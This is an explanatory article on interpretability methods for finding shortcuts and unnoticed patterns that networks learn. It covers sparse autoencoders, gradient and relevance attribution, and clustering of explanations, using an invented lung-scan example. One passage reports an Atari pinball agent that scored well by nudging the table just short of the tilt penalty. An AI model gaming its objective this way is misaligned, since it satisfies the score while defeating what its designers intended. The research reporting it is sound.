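# Finding patterns that a model learned and its designers overlooked, by attribution on internal features

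## What counts as a pattern that a model learned and its designers overlooked?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts these numbers over many examples until they settle. The trained network may find tumours in scans, predict the shape of a protein or continue a text, but nobody has written down the rules by which it does so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of such networks, starts from the fact that developers design the training but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Some of those mechanisms respond to regularities in the data that no designer had noticed. Such a regularity may be something true that humans had missed, or a coincidence in the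 training data that will make the network fail on other data.

### How training lets unnoticed patterns in

Training repeats one step many times. The network receives an example, such as a scan, and produces an output, such as a probability of cancer. A formula called the loss measures the gap between that output and the correct label as a single number. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Only the examples, the labels and the loss guide this process. If a bright spot in the corner of the image appears more often in scans labelled "cancer", then parameters that respond to the spot lower the loss, and training strengthens them just as it strengthens those that respond to a tumour.

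The standard examples come from image classifiers. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on networks that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide rather than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Fingers do predict "fish" in a collection of anglers' photographs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call such things unintended signals and argue that they are a problem because nobody intended them, whether or not they predict well. In the hardest case they construct, the unintended signal predicts the training labels perfectly, so the labels alone are no reason to prefer the intended signal.

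An invented case makes this easier to follow. A hospital trains a network to sort 10,000 lung scans into malignant and benign, with labels from biopsies. Two scanners supplied the images. Scanner A stands in the cancer clinic and made 3,000 of them, of which 60% show a malignant lesion; scanner B stands in a general ward and made 7,000, of which 20% do. Scanner A also prints a small mark in the corner of every image. After training, the network contains three internal features (directions or units in its inner activity that each respond to one recognisable kind of input):

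- one responds to the shape of the lesion, which radiologists use too;
- one responds to a fine texture in the tissue around the lesion, for which no doctor has a name;
- one responds to the scanner mark.

Guessing "benign" for every scan would be right 68% of the time, while guessing "malignant" for scans with the mark in the corner and "benign" for the rest would be right 74% of the time. Using the mark therefore lowers the error, although the mark has nothing to do with disease. The clinic that sent the patient is a confounder, a third factor that produces the correlation between mark and label.

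### Why designers miss them

Designers overlook patterns partly because there is so much data. Nobody inspects 10,000 scans pixel by pixel, and companies train language models on text at the scale of the web. Even a person who did look through the data would mostly find things she already had words for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and adds that it need not have any natural human description. According to the paper, researchers have so far done little to identify such concepts that matter to a model's computation. The texture in the scan example would be one.

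The usual check on a network is its accuracy on examples it did not see in training. If the hospital sets aside some of its own scans for this test, they come from the same two scanners, and the mark is as useful there as it was in training. A second network that ignored the mark and read lesion shapes more carefully could reach the same score. More generally, Barez and colleagues argue that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts, and that tests of behaviour cannot identify the mechanism. The two invented networks would score differently only on other data, such as scans from a hospital with a single scanner.

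A model can also reach correct answers by a harmless method that nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after taking the network apart.

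### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

Analyzing a network starts with its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They change with every input. Each position in a layer's list of activations is a neuron. One can also treat the whole list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, and then ask what a given direction in that space represents.

Early researchers looked for neurons that each stood for one thing and found some, but many other neurons responded to several things that seem unrelated to people. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. This works provided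 that each feature is rarely active. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers have also found single units with a clear meaning whose manipulation alters the output.

Superposition, if it holds, calls for a tool that can find more directions than there are neurons. The most popular one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. In the form that Marks and colleagues use, the equation is

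x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₙ(x)·vₙ + b + ε(x)

- x is the activation, the list of numbers that the SAE has to rewrite.
- v₁ to vₙ are the dictionary directions, one for each latent. Each has length one, and they stay the same for every input.
- f₁(x) to fₙ(x) are the weights, which give the strength of each latent on this particular input. Nearly all of them are zero.
- b is the bias, a fixed baseline that the SAE adds whatever the input.
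- ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the rest of the sum fails to reproduce.

Marks and colleagues gave their dictionaries 64 times as many latents as x has numbers. Training adjusts an SAE's directions and weights to keep the squared size of the error small, along with a penalty on the total of the weights that makes the sum sparse.

An invented example shows how reducing the reconstruction error can conflict with reducing the sparsity penalty. Here x = (1.3, 1.6), the bias is zero, and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce x exactly, with weights of 1.3 and 1.6. The third direction alone, with a weight of 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of 0.1. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of weight, the exact solution has a total loss of 0.29, all of it from the penalty. The single direction has a loss of 0.21, made up of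 a penalty of 0.20 and a squared error of 0.01. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate description with one active latent.

In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the reconstruction error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A pattern that a network uses can therefore be in the error term, where no latent represents it. There is a separate dispute over whether the latents themselves are trustworthy units.

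An SAE returns numbered directions without names. A researcher has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that her own expectations can influence the result again at this step. But SAEs appeal to people looking for overlooked patterns mainly because nobody has to list the concepts beforehand. Concept bottleneck models pass every decision through concepts that humans chose in advance, which cannot include a texture that has no name.

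### Represented and used

A probe, an older tool for finding information in activations, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property. To test for the scanner mark, they would label each scan "marked" or "unmarked" and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. The need for labels limits what a probe can find. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes identify only concepts that somebody was already looking for.

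A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may do nothing with it. One of Hu and colleagues' five principles of inference is to distinguish what a model represents from what its later computations use. They cite language models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. Neuroscientists met the same problem in people. They could decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicted how the person would categorise it.

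Showing that a network uses a feature takes different evidence, such as an ablation, in which a researcher sets the feature to zero, or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. Suppose a probe reads the scanner mark from the activations with 99% accuracy. If setting the mark feature to zero leaves the network's probability of cancer at 0.80, the network does not appear to use the mark, but a drop to 0.55 would show that it does. Attribution estimates such contributions for many features, usually from gradients, without a separate experiment for each.

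Ablating a feature may have little effect even if the feature matters when the model runs normally. Hu and colleagues point to language models in which later components partly made up for an ablated one.

### A fact, a shortcut or a quirk

Suppose the hospital's researchers have done all this and found that the texture feature contributes strongly to the diagnosis. They know something about their network, but they don't yet know what they have learned about lungs, because the texture could be any of three things.

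The pattern could be a discovery, meaning that it is new to humans and holds beyond this model and dataset. Tissue around malignant lesions would then change in a way that radiologists had not described, and the change would also appear in images from other scanners and hospitals. The pattern could also be a shortcut, which predicts the label in this dataset but has no lasting connection with the disease. For example, the software of scanner A may sharpen its images, and the "texture" may be a second scanner mark. Or the pattern could be a peculiarity of the model. In that case, this training run happened to combine several weak cues into one direction, the scans that activate it share no measurable property, and a network trained from another random start has no similar direction.

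A high attribution score is compatible with all three, because it measures what the network does with the feature, not where the feature comes from. The three can also overlap. For example, a real change in the tissue could show up more sharply on scanner A, and the feature would then be partly biology and partly hospital logistics.

Hu and colleagues make a similar main distinction, between discovery within a model and discovery beyond it. They argue that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may compute its answers differently from the process that generated the data. Confirming those hypotheses requires independent evidence from new datasets, experiments, or measurements in the field in question. By this standard, the Fourier method for clock arithmetic was a discovery within a model, and mathematicians learned nothing new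 about addition from it.

### "Microscope AI"

People hoped to learn about the world by inspecting trained models before SAEs were applied to language models. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who then led a team at OpenAI, had compared visualising networks to looking through a telescope, which teaches the viewer something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), brought the idea to a wider audience as "microscope AI". Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was accurate. He added that Nick Cammarata had coined the term and that the thinking owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

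Microscope AI was a proposal to train a model purely to predict, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people act on those insights, instead of building a system that acts by itself. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the example of Google Translate, whose value lies in its output. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program. Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and he expected more from other uses of interpretability. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) still included microscope AI, though two of its four criteria concern competitiveness.

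Another doubt was whether anyone would find such patterns. Olah expected that models beyond human level would form clear-cut but alien concepts, which people could still learn with enough effort. In a later review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan compared this with what had happened in Go. Players had learned much from the moves and win estimates of superhuman programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one. He could not tell whether that was for lack of trying.

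By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could describe microscope AI as a working application and list early cases, including chess concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. They argue that ordinary data analysis relies on human assumptions, typically looks for linear relationships and cannot handle very large datasets of mixed kinds. Neural networks can handle such datasets, but their findings had little scientific value while nobody could interpret them. They also argue that an AI which outperforms human-designed tools in a science probably represents something about the world that humans do not yet know. This inference seems too quick when the comparison uses data from a single source. The hospital's network might outscore its radiologists on the hospital's own scans simply because it uses the corner of the image, which the radiologists ignore.

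Sharkey and colleagues also raise a more practical obstacle. Few people combine skill in machine learning and interpretability with enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern, and the work requires all three. An engineer who came across the texture feature would need a radiologist to tell her that no textbook describes it.

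## How does attribution show which internal features a model used?

Ablating a feature directly measures its contribution to an output. If the hospital's network gives a scan a malignancy score of 5, and the score drops to 2 when a researcher sets the texture feature to zero, that feature contributed 3. Attribution estimates this difference for every feature at once.

### Replacing the ablation with a slope

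In symbols, the contribution of a feature with activation a is

y(a) − y(a₀)

- y is a single number taken from the output, such as the malignancy score or the logarithm of the probability of a certain word.
- a₀ is the baseline, the value that stands for the feature's absence. In the first examples below it is zero.

Measuring this exactly takes one extra run of the network per feature. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI write that they typically use an SAE with two million latents. At a hundred runs per second, ablating each latent once, at a single position in a single text, would take more than five hours. A researcher could skip latents whose weight is already zero, since setting them to zero changes nothing. But even in the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, each layer's output had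 an average of 54 to 108 active latents per token (a word or piece of a word), so a text of 100 tokens would still need more than 5,000 runs per layer.

The way around this is to treat y as a function of one activation and hold everything else fixed. The gradient, dy/da, is the slope of that function at the activation the feature actually had. If the slope stayed the same all the way from a to a₀, the output would change in proportion to the distance, which gives

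y(a) − y(a₀) ≈ (a − a₀) × dy/da

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and it is exact when the function is a straight line. It saves so much work because the backward pass, a procedure already used in training, calculates the gradient of one output number with respect to everything inside the network in a single sweep from output to input. To get the gradient for a latent, the program multiplies the gradient with respect to the layer's activations by the latent's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Two million attributions therefore require one ordinary run, one backward pass and some multiplication.

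Researchers call the exact measurement "activation patching", particularly when the replacement value comes from another input. They call the approximation "attribution patching". Papers use different sign conventions. Here, a positive attribution means that the feature raised y. Marks and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a feature that raises their metric gets a negative effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measure how much the loss rises after a latent is ablated. The loss is higher when an answer is less probable, so a positive score again means that the latent favoured the answer.

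### Activation, gradient and attribution

Suppose that the hospital's network calculates its malignancy score as 2a + 0.5b + 0c, where a, b and c are the activations of the lesion-shape, texture and scanner-mark features. This version of the network represents the mark but does not use it. On one scan, the values are:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion shape (a) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
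| Unnamed texture (b) | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Scanner mark (c) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The scanner mark is the most active feature but contributes nothing. The lesion shape has the steepest gradient, but the texture contributes more on this scan because there is so much of it. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, a gradient picks out latents that could produce a given answer, while attribution picks out those that were also active and so helped produce it.

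Features that are active together can also affect the output differently. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes four units in an image classifier that all responded to buttons and keys, often in the same places. When the picture showed a remote control, the two units for round buttons counted in favour of that label, the unit for typical keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth contributed nothing. For laptops, the pattern was nearly reversed. Someone looking only at activations might have merged the four into one "button" feature.

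### When the slope misleads

The approximation fails if the gradient at the current activation is unlike the gradient on the way to the baseline. Suppose the score is min(1, a), which rises with the activation a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a = 5 the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 5 × 0 = 0. But ablating the feature lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its true contribution is 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes this problem, called saturation, as a flattening of the output around the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that saturation can give even important features an attribution of zero. A search for overlooked patterns can therefore miss a feature because it is so strong that it has already determined the decision.

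Gradient times activation can also overstate a feature's contribution. If the score stays at zero until the activation a reaches 4 and then rises by 1 per unit, a feature at a = 5 has contributed 1, but gradient times activation gives 1 × 5 = 5.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), corrects both errors. It replaces the slope at the end point with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual value. For min(1, a), the slope is 1 over the first fifth of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/5 and the attribution is 5 × 1/5 = 1. A computer approximates the average from a limited number of points. With ten points at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5, the slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other eight (counting the corner at 1 as flat), so the average is also 1/5.

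Integrated gradients also has a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. However, a feature's attribution can differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone. For example, suppose the score is min(1, a + b) and both activations are 1. Ablating either feature alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the score to 0. Integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution of 0.5 if a and b move from the baseline together, but 0 if only one moves while the other stays at 1. Moving all features together takes less compute and reveals redundant features, but it doesn't estimate the effect of ablating a single feature.

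Integrated gradients requires a backward pass for every point on the line. Marks and colleagues could use ten points on a model with 70 million parameters. For models with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that using a separate path for each component takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and hands it down through the network, layer by layer, until the whole amount has reached the input. As Achtibat and colleagues set it out, the steps are:

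1. Run the network and store all activations. A unit j receives from each unit i below it the contribution zᵢⱼ, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The sum of these contributions is zⱼ.
2. Give the output unit a relevance equal to its score.
3. Divide the relevance Rⱼ of each unit among the units below in proportion to what they contributed. Unit i receives (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.
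4. Add up everything that unit i receives from above. That sum is its own relevance, and the procedure continues one layer further down.

In the scan example, the score is 5 and the three features contribute 2, 3 and 0, so their relevance is also 2, 3 and 0. Suppose three simpler units, p, q and r, lie below these features. The texture's activation of 6 consists of 4 from p and 2 from q, so p receives 4/6 of the texture's relevance of 3, which is 2, and q receives the remaining 1. The lesion shape's activation of 1 comes equally from q and r, so each receives half of its relevance of 2. The totals are 2 for p, 2 for q and 1 for r, which still add up to 5.

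This method still works when a function saturates. In the min(1, a) example, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the only feature that contributed, regardless of the slope. Its weakness is that it divides each contribution by their sum, which can be close to zero. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares become 30 and −29. Practical versions use modified rules to limit such large shares.

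At the level of pixels, the procedure produces a heatmap that mixes all the features together. The heatmap for the scan would mark the region of the lesion without showing whether its shape or its texture mattered. Concept relevance propagation, an extension by Achtibat and colleagues, separates the features by masking. As the program propagates relevance back toward the input, it sets the relevance of every unit in a chosen layer to zero except the one of interest, then continues. If it keeps only the texture, p receives 2, q receives 1 and r receives nothing. The resulting heatmap shows the texture alone, and its values add up to 3, the texture's total contribution. The calculation takes about as long as a backward pass.

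Relevance can also help name a feature. Achtibat and colleagues collect the inputs on which a feature was most relevant to a given output, instead of those that activate it most. For one group of units, the most activating images suggested "white strokes", while the most relevant ones showed that the network used the units to detect written characters.

### What counts as absence

The ranking of features can depend on the baseline. Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE latent, since most latents are zero on most inputs, but it is less natural for a pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks. With that baseline, a black pixel has an attribution of zero even if it is part of a dark lesion that the network relies on.

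Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average activation over a large collection of prompts as the baseline. In the scan example, suppose the lesion shape averages 0.2 over all the hospital's scans and the texture averages 5. The attributions become 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 for the shape and 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5 for the texture, so the shape now ranks above the texture. The texture still contributes 3 points to this scan's score, but it contributes 2.5 on average. An average baseline is therefore suited to finding what made this scan unusual.

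The baseline can also come from a paired input. Marks and colleagues compared "The teacher" with "The teachers" to find the features a language model uses to choose between "is" and "are". A feature that is equally active in both texts gets zero attribution. This makes pairs very precise, but someone has to decide beforehand how the two texts should differ, which is a serious drawback when searching without a hypothesis. When Marks and colleagues had only single texts, they used a baseline of zero.

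### Pooling scores over many examples

A single attribution describes one feature on one input, and the result may not hold for other inputs. Averaging over many inputs addresses this, and it works much better for internal features than for raw inputs. The pixel in row 40, column 12 shows lung tissue on one scan and a rib on the next, so its average attribution over 10,000 scans means little. The texture feature responds to the same kind of thing wherever it occurs, so its average shows how much the network generally relies on it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe this as an advantage over the older heatmaps, because the same latents recur across tokens and prompts, so averaging reduces the noise from choosing a particular text.

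How to pool a feature's effects depends on the data. If all texts follow one template, Marks and colleagues score a feature separately at each position, such as the subject and the verb of a sentence. Otherwise, they add up the feature's effects over all the tokens of each text and then take the mean over texts. A plain mean can hide a feature whose effects cancel out, such as one that adds 3 to the score on half the scans and subtracts 3 on the other half. Zhang and Wang average absolute values when they rank components, which keeps such a feature on the list but loses the direction of its effect.

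Many latents have high scores for dull reasons, for example because any fluent answer in English needs them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing remove these by contrast. They let the model answer the same prompt several times, choose one answer with the behaviour they want to explain and one without it, and subtract the attributions:

contrast score = attribution for the answer with the behaviour − attribution for the answer without it

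Suppose a latent for medical vocabulary adds 1.2 to the log-probability of both answers, while a latent for reckless advice adds 0.9 to one and subtracts 0.3 from the other. Their contrast scores are 0 and 1.2. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on it are the same and only the gradients differ. Averaging over many such pairs narrows the result further. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using answers the model produced, since the aim is to learn which latents caused an answer.

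Feature-level attribution also separates features that occupy the same part of an image. When an image classifier recognised a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, as heatmaps did for almost any bird. Achtibat and colleagues split the prediction into contributions from units for a red spot, black eyes, dots and stripes, and found that the dotted plumage contributed most.

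To test whether this helps people, they also trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. A separate group of 25 saw each type of explanation. Those who saw concept relevance maps with example images answered correctly in 89% of cases when the border mattered and 73% when it did not. The figures were 75% and 53% with the best of the ordinary heatmaps, and 54% and 50% with integrated gradients on pixels, which is hardly better than guessing. The integrated gradients group nevertheless reported the highest confidence. The study is good evidence that feature-level explanations help people check a suspicion, but because participants knew which artefact to look for, it did not test whether these explanations help people form one.

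### How close the estimates come

Researchers can check the approximation against the true effect on a small scale. Marks and colleagues did so on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was generally accurate for latents and for the SAE's error term, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably, so the team used that method for their experiments.

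Attribution may be less accurate for early features because so much of the network comes after them. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. The curvature at a neuron itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting for the neuron's curvature made the estimates worse.

Their estimates were far more accurate for latents than for whole components. They tested attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.77 but an estimated effect of 0.17, which moved it from seventh place to twenty-seventh. For about 2,500 SAE latents in each of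 two layers of GPT-2 Small, however, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.9999 in one layer and 0.9996 in the other. One likely reason is that replacing a single latent is a much smaller step than replacing a head's entire output, and the main part of the error grows with the square of the step size. But these correlations come from one small model and one task, and a few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation.

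Zhang and Wang also propose a correction that accounts for curvature and requires one more backward pass. It raised the estimate for the GPT-2 head to 0.40 and the head's rank to twelfth. On one task with another model, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the path into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. A single correction would also fail on the min(1, a) example, because both the slope and the curvature are zero on the flat part.

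Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared ways of ranking latents in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For 50 images from each of 100 classes, they set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another and recorded how fast the match between image and class name fell. They also started with all latents at zero and restored them in order of rank. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients did best overall. Integrated gradients did somewhat better once many latents had been removed, but took about ten times as much computation. Ranking by activation did poorly. In two of the models, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing to the match or reduced it.

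This was an easy case for the approximation because the latents came from the end of the network's last block, so little computation remained before the output. But the test also showed a risk in pooling. The rankings became much worse when Dreyer and colleagues averaged the attributions over 500 random images instead of images of the class in question.

### Testing the candidates

Attribution only estimates a feature's effect, so researchers use it to choose a short list of features for slower tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the hundred latents with the highest contrast scores. A hundred ablations take little time, and they can show how much the model depends on a high-scoring latent. Achtibat and colleagues found units that responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe, and set the twenty most relevant ones to zero in turn. The units had helped the network recognise the safe, but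 it could still do so without them. Ablating features in groups like this also detects redundant ones, such as a and b in min(1, a + b).

Steering tests whether a feature can change what the model does next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model wrote new answers, and had another model grade them. If the behaviour changes, that shows the feature can influence it, but not that the feature was responsible for it in the original answers, so steering cannot replace ablation.

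Neither test helps with a feature that never reached the list. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP\*, identified two reasons that attribution misses features in language models. One is saturation in attention, where a head already reads almost entirely from one token, so small changes make little difference. They correct for this by recalculating the attention step exactly. The other is cancellation, where a feature's positive and negative effects offset each other in the estimate. They randomly drop parts of the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel. To check for remaining misses, they patch random groups of low-ranked components. If the output hardly changes, any effect they missed is probably small.

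Marks and colleagues also compute an attribution for the SAE's error term, as they do for the latents. A high score for the error term means that the network used something the latents don't capture.

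## How can one search for a pattern without knowing what it is?

If the hospital's researchers suspect the scanner mark, they can ablate its feature and see whether the diagnoses change. If they have no particular pattern in mind, they need a search procedure. An SAE with 64 active latents per image produces 640,000 attributions for their 10,000 scans, and the procedure has to reduce these to a few dozen items that a person can inspect. The researchers don't have to specify the pattern in advance, but they do have to choose a rule for which items to inspect, and each rule misses some patterns.

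### Clustering explanations

A heatmap shows what a model used on one image, but a shortcut may appear on only a few images out of thousands. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. If a network relies on the lesion in most scans and on the corner mark in the rest, its heatmaps should form two groups, and a person needs to look at only a few from each. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

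SpRAy starts from a trained model and a set of images, usually all from one class:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another and divide them into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Look for gaps between the eigenvalues from step 3, which indicate whether the groups are distinct.
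5. Show the groups to a person, who judges what the model was using in each and whether that is legitimate.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common way to carry out the clustering. The similarity of two heatmaps is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

- hᵢ and hⱼ are the two heatmaps, written as lists of numbers.
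- ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them.
- σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the distance grows.

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. The program treats the heatmaps as points in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and often keeps only the links between near neighbours. It then calculates the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the table of similarities, D has the row totals of S on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that multiplication by L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When an eigenvalue is close to zero, strongly linked heatmaps have almost the same number in its eigenvector. The number of eigenvalues near zero therefore indicates the number of well-separated groups.

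Suppose the heatmap marks the lesion on four of six scans and the corner on the other two. If the similarity between heatmaps is 1 within each group and 0.05 between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.12, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The jump after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups. If all six heatmaps were identical, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the jump would come after the first. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues also give each heatmap a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering program can use to assign it to a group.

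### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep neural networks. Its heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups:

- the horse and its rider;
- a source tag (a line of text naming where the picture came from) in upright pictures;
- the same kind of tag in wide pictures;
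- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score. When the team pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the classifier had recognised as a car, the answer changed to "horse". A deep neural network with similarly high accuracy relied on the horse and rider instead, and its score hardly changed without the tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

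The horse case is weaker evidence for blind search than it seems, because the team had already spotted the tag on individual heatmaps before SpRAy recovered it. The aeroplane case is better evidence, because the team had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the problem. SpRAy then found large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and one of the groups consisted of images where the network relied on the padding at the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the program had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

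Even a clear group does not settle the judgement in step 5. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that had learned an Atari pinball game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the network moved the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. This scored very well in the software, but a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game. Whether the strategy counts as clever or as a fault depends on what people want the network to do.

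### From pixels to internal features

The heatmaps in these cases scored pixels, so the groups depended partly on where things were in the picture. That is probably why the source tag produced two groups, one for each picture format. Pixel heatmaps also cannot separate a lesion from a colour cast that covers the whole image.

The remedy is to replace the heatmaps in step 1 with the relevances that concept relevance propagation assigns to internal features, and to cluster those instead. The rest of the procedure stays the same. In the scan example, one scan might have the relevances (2, 3, 0) for lesion shape, texture and scanner mark, and another (0.5, 0, 4). Delzer and Bender point out that people cannot read attributions from deep layers as pictures, but a clustering program can still group them.

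Each group can then have a prototype, which in the simplest case is the average of its lists. A researcher compares a new scan with the prototypes to see which strategy the network followed. A scan far from all of them is unusual and may deserve a look. Dreyer and colleagues cite their own earlier work on prototypes as a way to analyse internal features across a whole dataset.

### Important features that nobody expected

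A group has to contain enough images to stand out. Dreyer and colleagues instead examined features one at a time in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the activations after CLIP's last block and allowed only the 64 strongest latents to be active on any image. They used two rules to pick out suspicious latents.

One rule looks for latents with high relevance and a low match with the expected labels. It requires a collection of images and a list of words that cover what people expect the model to recognise:

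1. For each latent, collect the images that activate it most strongly.
2. Use a separate, smaller CLIP model to score how well each word on the list describes these images.
3. Keep the latents that contribute strongly but for which even the best word scores poorly.
4. Let a person look at the images and say what they have in common.

The score in step 2 is the similarity between the word and the average of the images, minus the similarity between an empty text and the same average. If "fence" has a similarity of 0.25 and the empty text has 0.18, the score for "fence" is 0.07. The subtraction removes the part of the match that any text would have.

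In their experiments, Dreyer and colleagues used activation instead of attribution for this rule, keeping latents whose activation averaged more than 3.0 over their 20 top images. Activation doesn't depend on a particular text, which is an advantage, but the rule can then select latents that contribute nothing, as the team's ablations had shown.

With the roughly 21,000 class names of the image collection ImageNet-21k as the word list, the rule found latents for clip art, video game scenes, US states, car logos, watermarks, captions and the round shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0. Another latent responded to pairs of similar objects. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that surprising concepts like the pairs may correspond to novel patterns in the data. That seems to overstate their novelty, since people already know all of these concepts. The latents were unexpected only because a list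 of object names does not include them.

A truly new pattern would also be harder to recognise in step 4. For the 17,455 latents that were active on at least 20 images, the team measured how much the top images resembled one another. Most latents scored low, but those with stronger activations tended to score higher (correlation 0.75), so a threshold on activation removes many unreadable latents. The same threshold would also remove the hospital's texture feature if that feature were real but only weakly active.

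The other rule compares a latent's attribution with its normal range:

z = (R − μ) / σ

- R is the latent's attribution on the image in question.
- μ is its average attribution on a reference set.
- σ is its standard deviation on that set (not the σ of the similarity formula).

To look for failures, the team took about 200 images of each ImageNet class and calculated every latent's normal range for the class name. They then collected images from other classes that matched the same name almost as well as real members of the class did. They flagged latents on these images that had a z above 3, meaning more than three standard deviations above normal, and at least ten activations, and inspected those latents by hand.

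For example, a model may have a class named "crane", meaning the bird. A latent for steel girders contributes almost nothing on photographs of birds, say 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02. If it contributes 0.15 on a photograph of a building site, z is 7. Because of this flag, the researcher looks at the girders and sees that the model has matched the other meaning of the word.

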